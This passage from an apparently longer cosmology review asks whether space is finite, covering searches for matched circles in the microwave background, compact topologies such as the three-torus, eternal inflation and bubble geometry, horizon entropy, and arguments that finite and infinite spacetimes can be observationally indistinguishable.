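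Even then, the conclusion would assume that space beyond the horizon resembles space within it, because every measurement in this section comes from inside the observable universe. A region can be slightly denser than its surroundings, and so have closed geometry, even if space as a whole is flat or open, just as a hill on a plain curves like part of a ball. Nothing observed so far suggests that the observable universe lies in such a region, but no observation made from here could rule this out.

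## Searches for repeated patterns in the sky

Curvature describes the local geometry of space but doesn't determine how space joins up over longer distances. Rolling a sheet of paper into a cylinder doesn't stretch it, so the angles of a triangle drawn on it still add up to 180 degrees, but an ant walking round the cylinder returns to where it started. Space could also be flat in every measurement and close up like this. If the distance around were short enough, light would have had time to go all the way round, and astronomers would see the same places in more than one direction. They have searched for these repeats for decades, mostly in the cosmic microwave background (CMB), and have found none. The universe could still be flat and finite, with less than twice the volume of the part we can see.

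### Why flat space need not be infinite

Einstein's equations relate the curvature of spacetime at each point to the matter and energy there, so the same solution holds whether or not space connects back to itself far away. The way space connects as a whole is called its topology. In a space with a non-trivial topology, some closed loops cannot shrink to a point, like a rubber band round a cylinder. In *The Topology of the Universe*, Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) describe it as a long-standing misconception that measuring curvature would reveal the topology. Soon after Einstein published his closed model in 1917, the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter proposed a variant in which opposite points of its three-sphere are the same point, which halves the volume without changing the curvature.

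Flat space has exactly 18 possible topologies. Ten are compact, meaning finite in every direction, five are infinite in one direction, two are infinite in two, and one, ordinary Euclidean space, is infinite in all three. Closed and open space each allow infinitely many topologies, and nobody has classified the open ones.

### The three-torus

The simplest compact flat space is the three-torus. It is a cube with sides of length L in which each face is joined to the opposite one, so a traveller who leaves through the ceiling comes in through the floor. The traveller would notice nothing when crossing a face, and the cube could be drawn around any other point just as well. The space has no edge and no centre, its volume is L³, and its geometry is Euclidean everywhere.

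To work out what its inhabitants see, unfold it. Fill an infinite flat space with identical copies of the cube, stacked like boxes. A galaxy at position (x, y, z) then appears at every position

(x + aL, y + bL, z + cL)

where a, b and c are whole numbers. There is only one galaxy, but light can leave it in different directions and go round the universe a different number of times before it arrives, and each route produces its own image.

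If L were 10 billion light-years, the observable universe would have room for about 400 copies of the cube, so each place would appear about 400 times. The nearest images of the Milky Way would be 10 billion light-years away in six directions and would show it as it was more than seven billion years ago. Twelve more images, 14 billion light-years away along the diagonals of the cube's faces, would show it when it was even younger.

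Other flat spaces include a rotation, as in the quarter-turn space, where two pairs of faces join as in the torus but the third pair joins after a rotation of 90 degrees. Each successive image along that third direction is rotated by another quarter turn.

### Looking for the same galaxy twice

The most direct search is for repeated images of galaxies or quasars. Astronomers can look for individual matches or, in a method called cosmic crystallography, measure the distances between all pairs of objects in a catalogue. In a torus, unusually many pairs would lie exactly L apart.

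Both methods proved difficult. Two images of the same galaxy usually show it at different ages and from different sides, so they may not look alike. The catalogues are also incomplete, and their distances are uncertain. The spikes are less general than astronomers had hoped, because some topologies do not produce them.

Galaxy catalogues are also too shallow to show the same place twice. Given the limits from the CMB, a survey would have to reach a redshift of about 500 to do so, according to *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe* (Mihaylov, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues, 2026). That redshift corresponds to a time long before the first stars formed.

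### Matched circles in the microwave background

The CMB avoids the problem of age because all its light dates from the same moment. The light arriving now comes from the last scattering surface, a thin spherical shell of gas centred on the Earth and about 28 gigaparsecs (91 billion light-years) across.

Consider a torus with sides 80% as long as that diameter. In the unfolded picture, the nearest copy of the Earth is 73 billion light-years away and has a shell of its own. Two spheres of equal size intersect in a circle if their centres are less than one diameter apart, so there is a ring of gas that lies on both shells. Since the copy of the Earth is the Earth, we would see the ring twice, in opposite directions on the sky, with the same sequence of hot and cold spots around it. If d is the distance to the copy and D the diameter of the shell, the ring's angular radius α on the sky is given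 by

cos α = d / D

For the 80% torus, α is 37 degrees. As d approaches D the circles shrink, and beyond D there are none.

To search for them, a computer takes two circles of equal size on a CMB map, divides each into segments of a degree or less, lines them up and calculates how well the temperatures agree. It repeats this for other pairs of centres, other radii and other relative rotations, in steps of about a degree. Even a genuine pair would not agree perfectly, because moving gas shifts the temperature differently when seen from different sides, and the light passes through changing gravitational fields and dust on its way here. Simulations indicated that large enough circles would still stand out.

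The first maps good enough for this came from the Wilkinson Microwave Anisotropy Probe (WMAP), a NASA satellite launched in 2001. An early sign of matched circles came from a software error. The final WMAP search found no matches, which implies that no closed loop through the Earth is shorter than about 98.5% of the diameter of the last scattering surface, or 90 billion light-years. By the formula above, this corresponds to circles with a radius of 10 degrees. Copi and colleagues add that the search might have missed a copy of the Earth close to the plane of the Milky Way, where the galaxy's emission obscures the CMB. The Planck team repeated the search with better maps, but only for circles in opposite directions, and again found no match. Some of the WMAP researchers searched the Planck maps for circles in all directions and found none, but did not publish the result.

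WMAP's first maps showed weaker correlations between widely separated parts of the sky than the standard model predicts. In 2003, before these searches were complete, Jean-Pierre Luminet and colleagues suggested in *Nature* that this might be because space is too small to contain the longest waves. Their widely noticed proposal was the Poincaré dodecahedral space, a closed space made by gluing together the opposite faces of a slightly curved twelve-sided block after a small twist. Its volume is 1/120 that of a three-sphere of the same curvature. The model predicted matched circles, and one group reported a hint of them in 2004, but the more thorough WMAP searches found none. The weak correlations are still in the data. Some cosmologists attribute them to chance, and every attempt so far to explain them by topology has conflicted with the circle searches.

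### Correlations across the whole sky

A compact space would also affect the CMB even if we could not see any place twice. The hot and cold spots come from density waves in the early universe. In a torus, each wave has to match up with itself after going round, so only waves that fit a whole number of times along each side can exist. The longest wave parallel to an edge of the cube has length L, but the longest one towards a corner has length L/√3. Which waves exist therefore depends on direction, even though the geometry is the same in every direction.

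Cosmologists describe the sky as a sum of standard patterns, called multipoles, from the broadest to the finest. The strengths of different multipoles are statistically independent in infinite flat space but slightly correlated in a compact space, in a way that depends on the topology, its size and orientation, and often the observer's position. A likelihood search calculates all these correlations for one candidate space, works out how probable the observed sky would be in that space, and compares the result with the probability for infinite space. Each correlation is small, so only the combined effect of a great many could be detectable.

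The Planck team carried out such searches in 2013 and 2015 and found no evidence for any of the compact spaces it tried. For most of them, the limits in *Planck 2013 results. XXVI. Background geometry and topology of the Universe* (2013) are close to those from matched circles. The likelihood rose somewhat for certain orientations of spaces just too large to produce matched patterns. This is weak evidence, because a search that can rotate the space freely will usually find some orientation that fits the accidental features of a single sky.

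### How small a flat universe could still be

Take a cubic torus exactly at the circle limit, with L equal to 98.5% of D. The sphere inside the last scattering surface has a volume of (π/6)D³, so

L³ / ((π/6)D³) = (6/π) × 0.985³ ≈ 1.83

The whole universe would have 1.83 times the volume inside the last scattering surface, or about 1.7 times the volume of the observable universe. The sphere we see would reach slightly beyond the middle of each face of the cube, and the parts we cannot see would lie along its edges and in its corners. No point in the universe would be more than 78 billion light-years from us.

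The Planck likelihood search does not raise this minimum. For the cubic torus, *Planck 2015 results. XVIII. Background geometry & topology* (2015) gives a minimum side of six Hubble radii, or about 86 billion light-years, at roughly 3σ. That is 97% of the diameter of the last scattering surface, slightly less than the circle limit. Using the best-fitting parameters instead of averaging over them lowers the figure to 79%. For some other topologies, the Planck search reached 103%. Even if that figure applied to the cube, the minimum volume would increase only from 1.83 to 2.1 times that of the sphere.

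A torus can be smaller still if the faces of the block do not meet at right angles. For the same shortest loop, the volume is smallest when the copies of the Earth are arranged like cannonballs in the tightest possible stack, and it is then only 1.3 times the volume inside the last scattering surface. For any topology, the circle limit implies that a ball around the Earth with a diameter of 0.985D contains no place twice. The whole universe must therefore have at least the volume of that ball, which is 96% of the volume inside the last scattering surface.

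The minimum size derived from curvature in the previous section, several hundred observable universes, applies only to a three-sphere. It does not constrain the size of a universe with another topology.

### Loops that do not pass through the Earth

A circle search tests only loops that pass through the Earth. In a three-torus this restriction doesn't matter, since every observer sees the same arrangement of copies. Most other topologies have special axes or planes, and the length of the shortest loop through an observer depends on where the observer is.

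The quarter-turn space illustrates this. Suppose that its twisted direction is 30 billion light-years long and the other two are much longer. An observer on the axis of rotation who travels 30 billion light-years along it arrives back home. For an observer 60 billion light-years from the axis, the nearest copy is also 30 billion light-years further along, but a quarter turn has moved it sideways by √2 × 60, or 85 billion light-years. The straight distance to it is

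√(30² + 85²) ≈ 90 billion light-years

This observer would be at the limit of the circle searches, in a universe with a loop a third as long as the shortest one the searches could detect.

This effect is limited because the copies are upright again after four quarter turns, so every observer has a copy no more than four twisted lengths away. In a sixth-turn space the copies take six steps to line up, the most for any flat space with one exception. Copi and colleagues accordingly report that in flat spaces that preserve left and right, the shortest loop anywhere can be as little as one sixth as long as the shortest loop through us. The exception is a slab, infinite in two directions, whose ends join after a rotation by an arbitrary angle. The copies there may never line up, and the shortest loop can be arbitrarily short compared with ours. In spaces that turn a left hand into a right hand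 along some loops, the shortest loop is at least half as long as ours.

These results come from COMPACT, an international collaboration that since 2022 has been recalculating how each topology would look from each position within it. The Planck likelihood searches covered only a few spaces with restricted shapes, so most twisted flat spaces remain untested just beyond the circle limit. The constraints are weakest for observers far from an axis.

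A closed universe could also be a lens space, which is a three-sphere divided into p equal parts, of which only one is real and the others are its images. A second number, q, describes the twist between them. The lens space has 1/p of the three-sphere's volume, and p can be any whole number, so a lens space can be almost perfectly flat and still be small. *Cosmic topology. Part IId. Eigenmodes and correlation matrices of lens spaces* (Martin Barandiaran, Petretti and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any positive curvature, however small, there are lens spaces in which some observers' nearest copy lies at a distance between 98.5% and 110% of the diameter of the last scattering surface. Such observers would have found no circles so far, but might still detect the topology through correlations. More precise measurements of curvature would never exclude all of these spaces.

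### How much further the searches could reach

COMPACT uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to judge whether a topology is detectable. This is the average natural logarithm of the odds by which data from a universe with that topology would favour it over the corresponding space without extra loops. A value of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and cosmologists often treat it as a rough threshold. A real detection would require much higher odds, because a search has to try many shapes, sizes and orientations, and one of them may fit by chance.

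With perfect CMB temperature and polarisation data, the divergence for the simplest lens spaces falls to 1 when the nearest copy is 1.07 diameters away. It then drops about tenfold with each further 0.15 diameters. Martin Barandiaran and colleagues found that this result depends almost entirely on the distance to the nearest copy, and hardly on p or, therefore, on curvature. The limit was highest in their sample, at 1.11 diameters, for an observer with two equally close pairs of copies in different directions. For a cubic torus, Mihaylov and colleagues put the CMB limit at 1.12 diameters. Copi and colleagues mention some flat spaces that remain distinguishable up to about 1.3 diameters. Their preliminary estimate for a full search of the existing Planck data is 1.05 diameters for all topologies. The planned Japanese satellite LiteBIRD, which will measure polarisation over the whole sky, could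 in principle extend this to 1.2.

Three-dimensional maps of the universe contain much more information than the CMB. The CMB comes from a surface, and many different waves inside the sphere combine into the same pattern on it. Mihaylov and colleagues estimate that the volume contains about 30 times as many useful independent waves as the surface. They calculated the divergence for a perfect, noiseless survey of everything out to the last scattering surface, and found that a cubic torus would be detectable up to 1.37 diameters. They report a gain over the CMB of up to 25% in scale. For the cube, the gain in volume is 83%. A quarter-turn space gave a similar improvement.

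| Cubic torus | Side (diameters of the last scattering surface) | Volume compared with the sphere inside that surface |
|---|---|---|
| Planck likelihood limit, 2015 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Circle limit | 0.985 | 1.8 |
| Limit of ideal CMB data | 1.12 | 2.7 |
| Limit of an ideal three-dimensional survey | 1.37 | 4.9 |

No real survey will come close to this ideal. To simplify the calculation, the team replaced the sphere with a cube large enough to contain at least as much information as the CMB. They also assumed that the size and orientation of the torus were known in advance, whereas a search would have to vary up to 11 parameters. Current galaxy surveys reach redshifts of about 2 or 3 over part of the sky. Radio telescopes that detect hydrogen might eventually map the universe out to a redshift of about 27, 82% of the way to the last scattering surface, if astronomers can remove the far brighter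 emission from our own galaxy.

The polarisation of the CMB also carries information about the shape of the universe, though some of it adds little. It consists of E-modes, which density waves produce, and B-modes, which on the largest scales would come mainly from gravitational waves in the early universe. Nobody has yet detected those gravitational waves. To test how much B-modes would add, Himeno, Nishizawa and Ichiki (2026), in *Limited Impact of CMB B-mode Polarization on Constraints on Cosmic Topology*, simulated 100 skies in an infinite flat universe and measured how badly cubic tori of different sizes fitted them. When the side of the torus equalled the diameter of the last scattering surface, E-modes made the torus fit noticeably worse, mostly through their correlation with temperature. B-modes added very little, even with perfect data, because they respond to shorter waves than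 temperature does, and a torus of this size mainly alters the longest ones.

The result covers only the cubic torus and the broadest patterns on the sky, multipoles 2 to 10. Himeno and colleagues also assumed that B-modes are uncorrelated with temperature and E-modes, which need not be true in a compact space. In earlier COMPACT calculations, the information from gravitational waves kept increasing at finer scales, so B-modes may be more useful there.

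These forecasts all depend on the initial strength of the longest waves. Most assume that the usual pattern, in which waves of all lengths start with nearly equal strength, continues up to the size of the universe. Noltmann, Tamosiunas and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmic topology. Part IIc. Detectability with non-standard primordial power spectrum*, varied this assumption for the six compact flat spaces that preserve left and right. Some changes made the topology easier to detect, and others made its signal too weak for observations to reveal.

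### What a null result can never show

Matched circles would prove that space closes up in at least one direction. Proving that a flat universe is finite would require copies of the Earth in three independent directions, because a flat space that repeats in only one direction is still infinite in the others. Even a real pattern could make a finite universe look infinite. Martin Barandiaran and colleagues point out that every lens space is finite, but in a nearly flat one, the copies close enough to observe are arranged as they would be in a flat space that is infinite in one or two directions.

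A failed search for repetition can only set a minimum length for the loops through our position. Many cosmologists expected the searches to fail anyway, because inflation would probably have stretched any repetition beyond what we can observe. The predictions for a torus approach those for infinite space as the torus grows, so the likelihood levels off instead of falling. Without an upper limit assumed beforehand, an unlimited range of larger sizes fits equally well, so the Planck team declined to convert its 2015 likelihood curves into probabilities for the size of the universe.

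Waiting would extend the searches only a little. The last scattering surface moves outwards as light from more distant gas arrives, but if dark energy is constant, its radius will never exceed about 62 billion light-years. An observer on Earth will therefore never see matched circles if the shortest loop through Earth's position is longer than about 124 billion light-years. A cubic torus 200 billion light-years across would have only 19 times the volume of the observable universe, but observers on Earth could never distinguish it from infinite space by any of these methods.

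## What theories of the early universe say about its extent

No observation from Earth could tell a very large finite universe from an infinite one, so cosmologists who think space is infinite rely on theory. Their main argument comes from inflation, the burst of rapid expansion that many of them think came before the hot Big Bang. Inflation would make the whole universe enormous compared with the part we see, but it would make the universe infinite only with further assumptions, including one about what "space at one time" means.

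### Inflation and e-folds

In the usual models of inflation, a field called the inflaton filled the very early universe with energy whose density hardly fell as space expanded. Such energy drives expansion at a nearly constant rate H, so distances grow exponentially, in proportion to e^(Ht). Cosmologists measure this growth in e-folds. Each e-fold multiplies distances by e, about 2.7, and volumes by e³, about 20. Sixty e-folds multiply distances by about 10²⁶. Inflation ended when the inflaton's energy turned into a hot gas of particles, and expansion then slowed.

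Alan Guth, who proposed inflation in 1981, reviews the reasons for believing in it in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. One is the flatness of space. In ordinary expansion, any relative difference between the actual density and the critical density grows with time. For space to be as flat as it is now, the two must have agreed to about one part in 10¹⁵ when the universe was one second old. Inflation shrinks this difference. The curvature parameter Ωk falls in proportion to e^(−2N) after N e-folds, so sixty e-folds reduce it by a factor of about 10⁵². Inflation also explains why the CMB has almost the same temperature in every direction, because everything we can see grew from a patch small enough to have settled to a single temperature before inflation began.

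Sixty or seventy e-folds are enough to explain these facts, but inflation need not have stopped there. Guth notes that it is easy to construct theories that give far more, and infers that the observed universe is "only an infinitesimal fraction" of the whole. Even a few extra e-folds make the universe much larger. The closed universe with Ωk = −0.0031, for example, has about 800 times the volume of the observable universe. If inflation had lasted ten e-folds longer, Ωk would be about −6 × 10⁻¹², far too small to measure, and the volume would be nearly 10¹⁶ times that of the observable universe.

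It would still be finite. Any finite number of e-folds multiplies the volume by a finite factor, so a finite space stays finite, and a space that is infinite afterwards was infinite before. Nor do we know how many e-folds there were. The density variations that astronomers can observe record only the last 40 to 60, according to Guth and Nomura (2012), in *What can the observation of nonzero curvature tell us?*

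### Eternal inflation

In many models inflation ends in one place while continuing elsewhere. Guth illustrates this with a region of false vacuum, a state in which the inflaton is temporarily stuck at high energy. In his example, the region triples in size over a certain period, and inflation ends in a third of it, which becomes a "pocket universe" with its own hot Big Bang. That leaves two inflating regions, each as large as the original. After another such period there are four, then eight, and so on without end.

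The outcome depends on whether the false vacuum expands faster than it decays. If bubbles of lower energy form at a rate λ per unit volume and time, the inflating volume grows as

exp[(3H − 4πλ/3H³) t]

in units where the speed of light is 1. Aguirre (2007), in *Eternal Inflation, past and future*, derives this and concludes that inflation never ends globally if λ is less than 9H⁴/4π, or about 0.7 bubbles in a cube one Hubble radius across per Hubble time. Any given point will almost certainly leave the false vacuum sooner or later, but the total inflating volume keeps growing.

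Inflation can also be eternal without a false vacuum, when the inflaton rolls slowly down a gentle slope in its energy. During one e-fold, a region of Hubble size grows into about 20, and quantum fluctuations push the field up or down in each. If the field has more than a one in 20 chance of being pushed up further than it rolls down, the number of regions high on the slope increases, and inflation continues forever somewhere.

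Guth thinks inflation is almost always eternal. Aguirre agrees that most of the single-field models proposed so far appear to be eternal, but he describes the general arguments as "fairly hand-wavy and qualitative" and mentions two-field models that are not eternal. He also quotes the physicist Neil Turok, who objects that the calculations break every known principle of theoretical physics, including energy conservation. Aguirre replies that this objection applies only to the slow-roll version, because the calculations for the decay of a false vacuum are well understood.

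Eternal inflation produces infinitely many pocket universes, or bubbles, given unlimited time, but in Guth's illustration their number is finite after any finite number of steps. The claim that space is already infinite depends on the geometry inside a single bubble.

### Infinite space inside a finite bubble

In 1980 Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia worked out how a false vacuum decays when gravity is included. In a false vacuum, the inflaton sits in a dip in its energy and cannot roll out, but it can tunnel through the barrier. A small bubble of lower energy then appears, and its wall soon expands at almost the speed of light.

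The geometry is easiest to follow if we ignore gravity and let the bubble start at a single point at time t = 0. For someone using clocks at rest outside, the bubble at time t is a ball of radius ct, which is finite. Now suppose that matter moves outwards from the starting point at every speed below that of light, and that each piece carries a clock set to zero at the start. Moving clocks run slow, so a clock at distance x reads

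τ = √(t² − x²/c²)

Inside the bubble, density and temperature depend on τ, so the inhabitants would naturally define "now" as all the events with the same τ. The clock at the centre reads one year when t is one year. A clock very near the wall reads one year when t is 100 years, and one still closer to the wall does so when t is a million years. Measured through the inhabitants' space, the two clocks near the wall are 5.3 and 14.5 light-years from the centre, and this distance has no upper limit. The inhabitants' space at τ = 1 year is therefore infinite, and it has the open, negatively curved geometry. This infinite space fits inside a bubble that is always finite from outside because the space includes events from the whole of the outside observer's infinite future.

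Relativity permits both ways of slicing spacetime into space and time, but Aguirre argues that slicing by τ is far more appropriate inside the bubble because it gives a uniform universe that evolves like ours. *Drawing conformal diagrams for a fractal landscape* describes the same situation using surfaces of equal temperature, which have infinite volume inside the bubble even though the bubble occupies a finite interval of the background space in comoving coordinates.

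Real bubbles would collide with others, which breaks the symmetry. *Born in an Infinite Universe* (2010), by Aguirre and Max Tegmark, argues that collisions never prevent a bubble from containing an infinite connected region. The paper extends the conclusion to the other kinds of eternal inflation. The boundary where inflation stops being eternal is an infinite surface, and the slow-roll inflation that follows stretches and smooths it, so the surface on which the hot Big Bang begins is also infinite. For slow-roll eternal inflation, this is an expectation, because nobody can yet calculate the spacetime reliably.

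Ellis and Stoeger (2010), in *A Note on Infinities in Eternal Inflation*, reject the claim that an infinite space appears at once. A real bubble starts as a small region, and they show that this changes the timing. Take an event in that region at a small distance ε from the centre, and compare it with an event on the surface of constant τ, at distance x on the same side. In units where c is 1, the square of the proper time between them is

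τ² − ε² + 2εx

which grows without limit as x increases. A process that depends on the whole initial region therefore takes longer and longer to affect more distant parts of the surface, and never finishes. Ellis and Stoeger conclude that the bubble is finite at every time and only tends towards infinity.

The calculation is right, but the conclusion also depends on Ellis and Stoeger's assumption that spacetime comes into being gradually as events happen, so that the distant parts of the surface do not exist yet. On the more common view that all of spacetime is equally real, the infinite surface exists whatever the size of the initial region. *Is there paradox with infinite space?* objects that the idea of a finite region becoming infinite in this way "suffers from a lack of gauge invariance", meaning that it depends on the choice of time coordinate. The claim that the bubble is finite depends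 on that choice too. The dispute matters less for sums over all of history, because Ellis and Stoeger accept that the number of galaxies in such a bubble may grow without limit.

### Universes that begin finite

Quantum cosmologists have tried to calculate the probability that a universe appears "from nothing", meaning from zero size. The best-known proposals, from the early 1980s, start with a closed universe, a three-sphere. Linde (2004), in *Creation of a Compact Topologically Nontrivial Inflationary Universe*, explains that a closed universe driven by inflaton energy cannot be smaller than about one Hubble radius, so it has to tunnel to that size because it cannot grow smoothly from zero.

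In the tunnelling proposal, developed by Alexander Vilenkin and Linde, the probability that a universe starts with inflaton energy density V, in Planck units, is roughly exp(−24π²/V), which strongly favours a high-energy start. If inflation can occur only at V = 10⁻¹², the probability is about one in 10 to the power 10¹⁴. In the no-boundary proposal of James Hartle and Stephen Hawking, time has no starting edge, and the exponent has a plus sign. The formula therefore favours the lowest energies, at which little or no inflation would occur. Linde thinks the no-boundary formula describes how universes end up rather than how they begin.

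Whichever sign is correct, the universe starts with a finite volume, and ordinary inflation enlarges that volume but keeps it finite. Infinite space could still arise later if the closed universe is in a false vacuum, because bubbles can form in it, and the space inside each bubble can be infinite on slices of constant τ.

Linde suggests that the universe began as a small compact space that was flat or open, such as a three-torus. The barrier in the closed case comes from the curvature of the three-sphere. A flat torus has no such curvature, so it can grow from an arbitrarily small size without tunnelling.

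He also describes a hot start, in which a torus one Planck length across, at the Planck density, would contain only a few particles. Its size grows as the square root of time, while the distance light can travel grows in proportion to time, so the particles soon circle the torus many times and spread out evenly. The density of radiation falls as the fourth power of the size until the inflaton's energy dominates and inflation begins. For V = 10⁻¹², this happens when the torus is about 1,000 Planck lengths across, a thousandth of the Hubble radius at that time. A closed universe full of radiation would normally collapse before then. To last that long, it would have to start with about a billion regions that had never been in contact but were already nearly uniform.

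Linde concluded that compact flat and open universes should be "a rule rather than an exception". His argument applies only if inflation cannot occur near the Planck density. It also requires that the Casimir energy, the quantum energy a field acquires in a small closed space, not bring the barrier back, as a negative value could. He later allowed, in *On the problem of initial conditions for inflation* (2017), that anthropic considerations might offset the low probability of closed universes, since nobody would exist to observe the failures.

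The open version has further difficulties. *Decoupling Inflation From the String Scale* (2009) develops it with a compact hyperbolic space but must assume that the space was extremely uniform when it appeared. *Compact hyperbolic universe and singularities* shows that an inflating universe of this kind cannot be extended into the past beyond a certain horizon, and concludes that an open universe is not compact if it inflated. That conclusion assumes that spacetime must continue past the horizon, but in Linde's picture the universe has a quantum beginning.

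Inflation would normally have stretched the torus beyond what we can observe, so the failure to find repeated patterns is no evidence against a compact beginning. Mihaylov and colleagues point out that an observable topology would require physics beyond standard inflation.

### What measurable curvature would rule out

Curvature offers a better test of eternal inflation. Two papers from 2012 reached similar conclusions about this test, with a threshold of 10⁻⁴ for either positive or negative curvature.

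Slow-roll eternal inflation produces very large differences in density over distances much greater than the observable universe. These differences would slightly curve our region, positively or negatively, and would also produce the quadrupole, the broadest pattern in the CMB. In *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation*, Kleban and Schillo (2012) calculated that density differences on this scale affect the curvature and the quadrupole by nearly the same amount. Since the observed quadrupole is about one part in 100,000, these differences are very unlikely to have produced an Ωk larger than 10⁻⁴.

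The interior of a bubble that forms from a false vacuum is open from the start. It then needs about 60 e-folds of ordinary inflation to become flat enough for galaxies to form. If it had only slightly more, some open curvature could still be measurable. Known kinds of bubble formation do not produce closed curvature.

| Measured Ωk | Slow-roll eternal inflation just before our Big Bang | Bubble from a false vacuum |
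|---|---|---|
| Below −10⁻⁴ (closed) | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Between −10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴ | Fits | Fits |
| Above 10⁻⁴ (open) | Conflicts | Fits |

Guth and Nomura agree that closed curvature beyond the threshold would exclude the eternally inflating multiverse as physicists currently understand it. In their view, open curvature would point to a bubble origin and also count against some versions of the "measure", the rule for comparing how often things happen in a universe where everything possible happens infinitely often. These versions weight each region by its volume after inflation, so each extra e-fold of inflation multiplies a region's weight by about 20. That makes barely sufficient inflation, and therefore visible curvature, very unlikely. Open curvature would also suggest that the length of inflation was an accident, and that we observe nearly the minimum amount because galaxies could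 not have formed with much less.

Kleban and Schillo list several loopholes in these tests. A universe might leave the false vacuum by some unknown process that gives closed curvature. Open curvature would not rule out a stage of slow-roll eternal inflation before the false vacuum from which our bubble formed. They add that eternal inflation is still far from fully understood.

Current data contain a hint that space is open. If dark energy is constant, the estimated Ωk is about 0.0027, far above the threshold. If this result held up, it would favour the bubble picture, in which space inside the bubble is infinite. A finding that space is closed would damage the case for eternal inflation.

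### A finite number of possible states

The universe could also be finite in the number of different states it can be in. This idea comes from the thermodynamics of horizons. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, and in 1977 Gary Gibbons and Hawking extended the result to the event horizon of an accelerating universe. In Planck units the entropy is a quarter of the area:

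S = A / (4 l²)

where l is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. If dark energy is constant, our event horizon will settle at a proper radius of 17.3 billion light-years, or 1.64 × 10²⁶ metres. Its area will then be 3.4 × 10⁵³ square metres, and S is about 3 × 10¹²². Entropy is the logarithm of a number of states, so the number itself is e raised to the power 3 × 10¹²². That is unimaginably large but finite.

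Under the more general area bound, the area of a region's boundary limits how much information the region can hold. Physicists disagree about what this implies for the universe as a whole. Around 2000, Tom Banks and Willy Fischler proposed that a universe with constant dark energy has only a finite number of distinguishable quantum states, and that this number determines the density of dark energy. At about the same time, Raphael Bousso argued in *Positive vacuum energy and the N-bound* that no observer in a universe with positive vacuum energy can access more entropy than the horizon value, whatever else the universe contains.

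Ning Bao, Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh argued in *The Hilbert Space of Quantum Gravity Is Locally Finite-Dimensional* (2017) that any limited region of space has a Hilbert space of finite dimension. A Hilbert space is the mathematical space of all the quantum states a system can have, and its dimension is the number of states that a perfect measurement could tell apart. In ordinary quantum field theory this number is infinite, because a field can vary over arbitrarily small distances. Gravity prevents this, since packing too much energy into a region makes a black hole.

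A finite number of states per region does not limit the number of regions. Each square of an endless chessboard can hold only a few different pieces, but the board has infinitely many possible arrangements. Concluding that everything has finitely many states requires the further assumption that the regions beyond our horizon are not additional parts of the world. Some physicists accept this assumption and regard the outside as another description of what is within and on the horizon, much as some theories treat the interior of a black hole.

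Aguirre finds such views interesting but doubts that they make the outside unnecessary. In his example, we might be able to describe everything a person will experience in the next ten minutes using only what lies within five light-minutes. But the Sun is farther away than that, and explaining sunlight without it would be extremely complicated. The example shows that the larger description is more useful, but not that the outside contains independent states.

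Finite-state proposals also imply that the universe, if isolated, would eventually return arbitrarily close to any state it has been in. Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind argued in 2002 that most conditions compatible with life in such a universe would arise from random fluctuations and would look much less orderly than what we see. A universe whose dark energy does not last forever could avoid this problem, but it would have no permanent horizon, and so no finite entropy calculated from one.

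Even if the finite-state view is correct, it does not determine the volume of space. A universe containing only constant dark energy has a horizon with a definite area, but its spacetime can be sliced into finite closed spaces, and part of it can also be sliced into infinite flat ones. Carroll himself asked in a 2025 talk whether the universe is truly infinite or "merely quite large", in the words of a Quanta Magazine article quoted by Longreads (2026).

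### From the visible part to the whole

Inflation, the area bound and measured curvature can tell us about all of space only if we extend them beyond the horizon. Cosmologists usually do this by assuming the cosmological principle, which holds that space is much the same everywhere on large scales. They can test it only inside the observable universe. The cosmologist George Ellis compares us to an ant on a sand dune in the Sahara, which would conclude that the world consists of sand dunes. Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, uses the comparison to argue against extrapolating to the whole universe. Butterfield (2014), in *On Under-determination in Cosmology*, is also broadly sceptical of using the principle to choose between models that fit the same data.

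Schwitzgebel, writing in Nautilus, nevertheless considers infinite space a reasonable default, because leading cosmologists regard it as the natural consequence of inflation and there is no evidence of an edge or a closed topology. That lack of evidence is weak support for infinite space, since inflation would also hide a closed topology. Eternal inflation is also in tension with the cosmological principle, because it would make the universe extremely uneven on the largest scales. Kleban and Schillo point out that space as a whole would then have no well-defined curvature.

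Even perfect instruments might not reveal whether space is finite. The philosopher of physics David Malament gave a simple example in *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-Times* (1977), building on work by Clark Glymour. In one universe, space is an infinite line that contracts and then expands so fast that a light ray travelling forever crosses only a limited stretch of the comoving grid. An observer who lived forever would therefore see only a limited stretch too. In a second universe, space is a circle, made by cutting out a piece of the line exactly that long and joining its ends. No observer in either universe could ever find out whether space was infinite or finite.

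The same may be true of our universe if dark energy is constant, because a large enough flat torus could contain everything an observer here will ever see, arranged exactly as it would be in an infinite space.

Malament called one spacetime weakly observationally indistinguishable from another if, for every event in the first, the second contains an event with an identical past light cone. Nobody in the first spacetime can then know which of the two they live in. He conjectured that almost every spacetime has such a counterpart, and sketched a way to build one by stringing together copies of past light cones.

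Manchak (2008), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved the conjecture. Manchak chooses a sequence of events whose past light cones together cover the original spacetime, and assigns each cone to its own copy of that spacetime. Slits cut outside the cones then join infinitely many copies into a chain connected by wormholes, with extra copies between the links to leave room for the cuts. Every past light cone in the original appears undisturbed somewhere in the chain, although the chain as a whole is a different spacetime. The construction preserves every local property, so requiring Einstein's equation to hold everywhere does not exclude it. The only exceptions are spacetimes in which a single event has everything in its past, and those allow a kind of time travel.

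The chain contains infinitely many copies, so even a universe of finite volume has an infinite counterpart. Manchak stresses that pooling the observations of all possible observers would not distinguish the two. Ants stationed everywhere on Earth could not rule out a different world that reproduced all their observations in another arrangement.

In *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene! Against the Observational Indistinguishability of Spacetimes*, Fano and Cinti (2021) object that no physical process would produce Manchak's spacetimes, and that a spacetime is not reasonable just because it locally matches a reasonable one. Manchak accepts that the chain is artificial, but says its purpose is to show that the inference from all possible observations to the structure of the whole fails.

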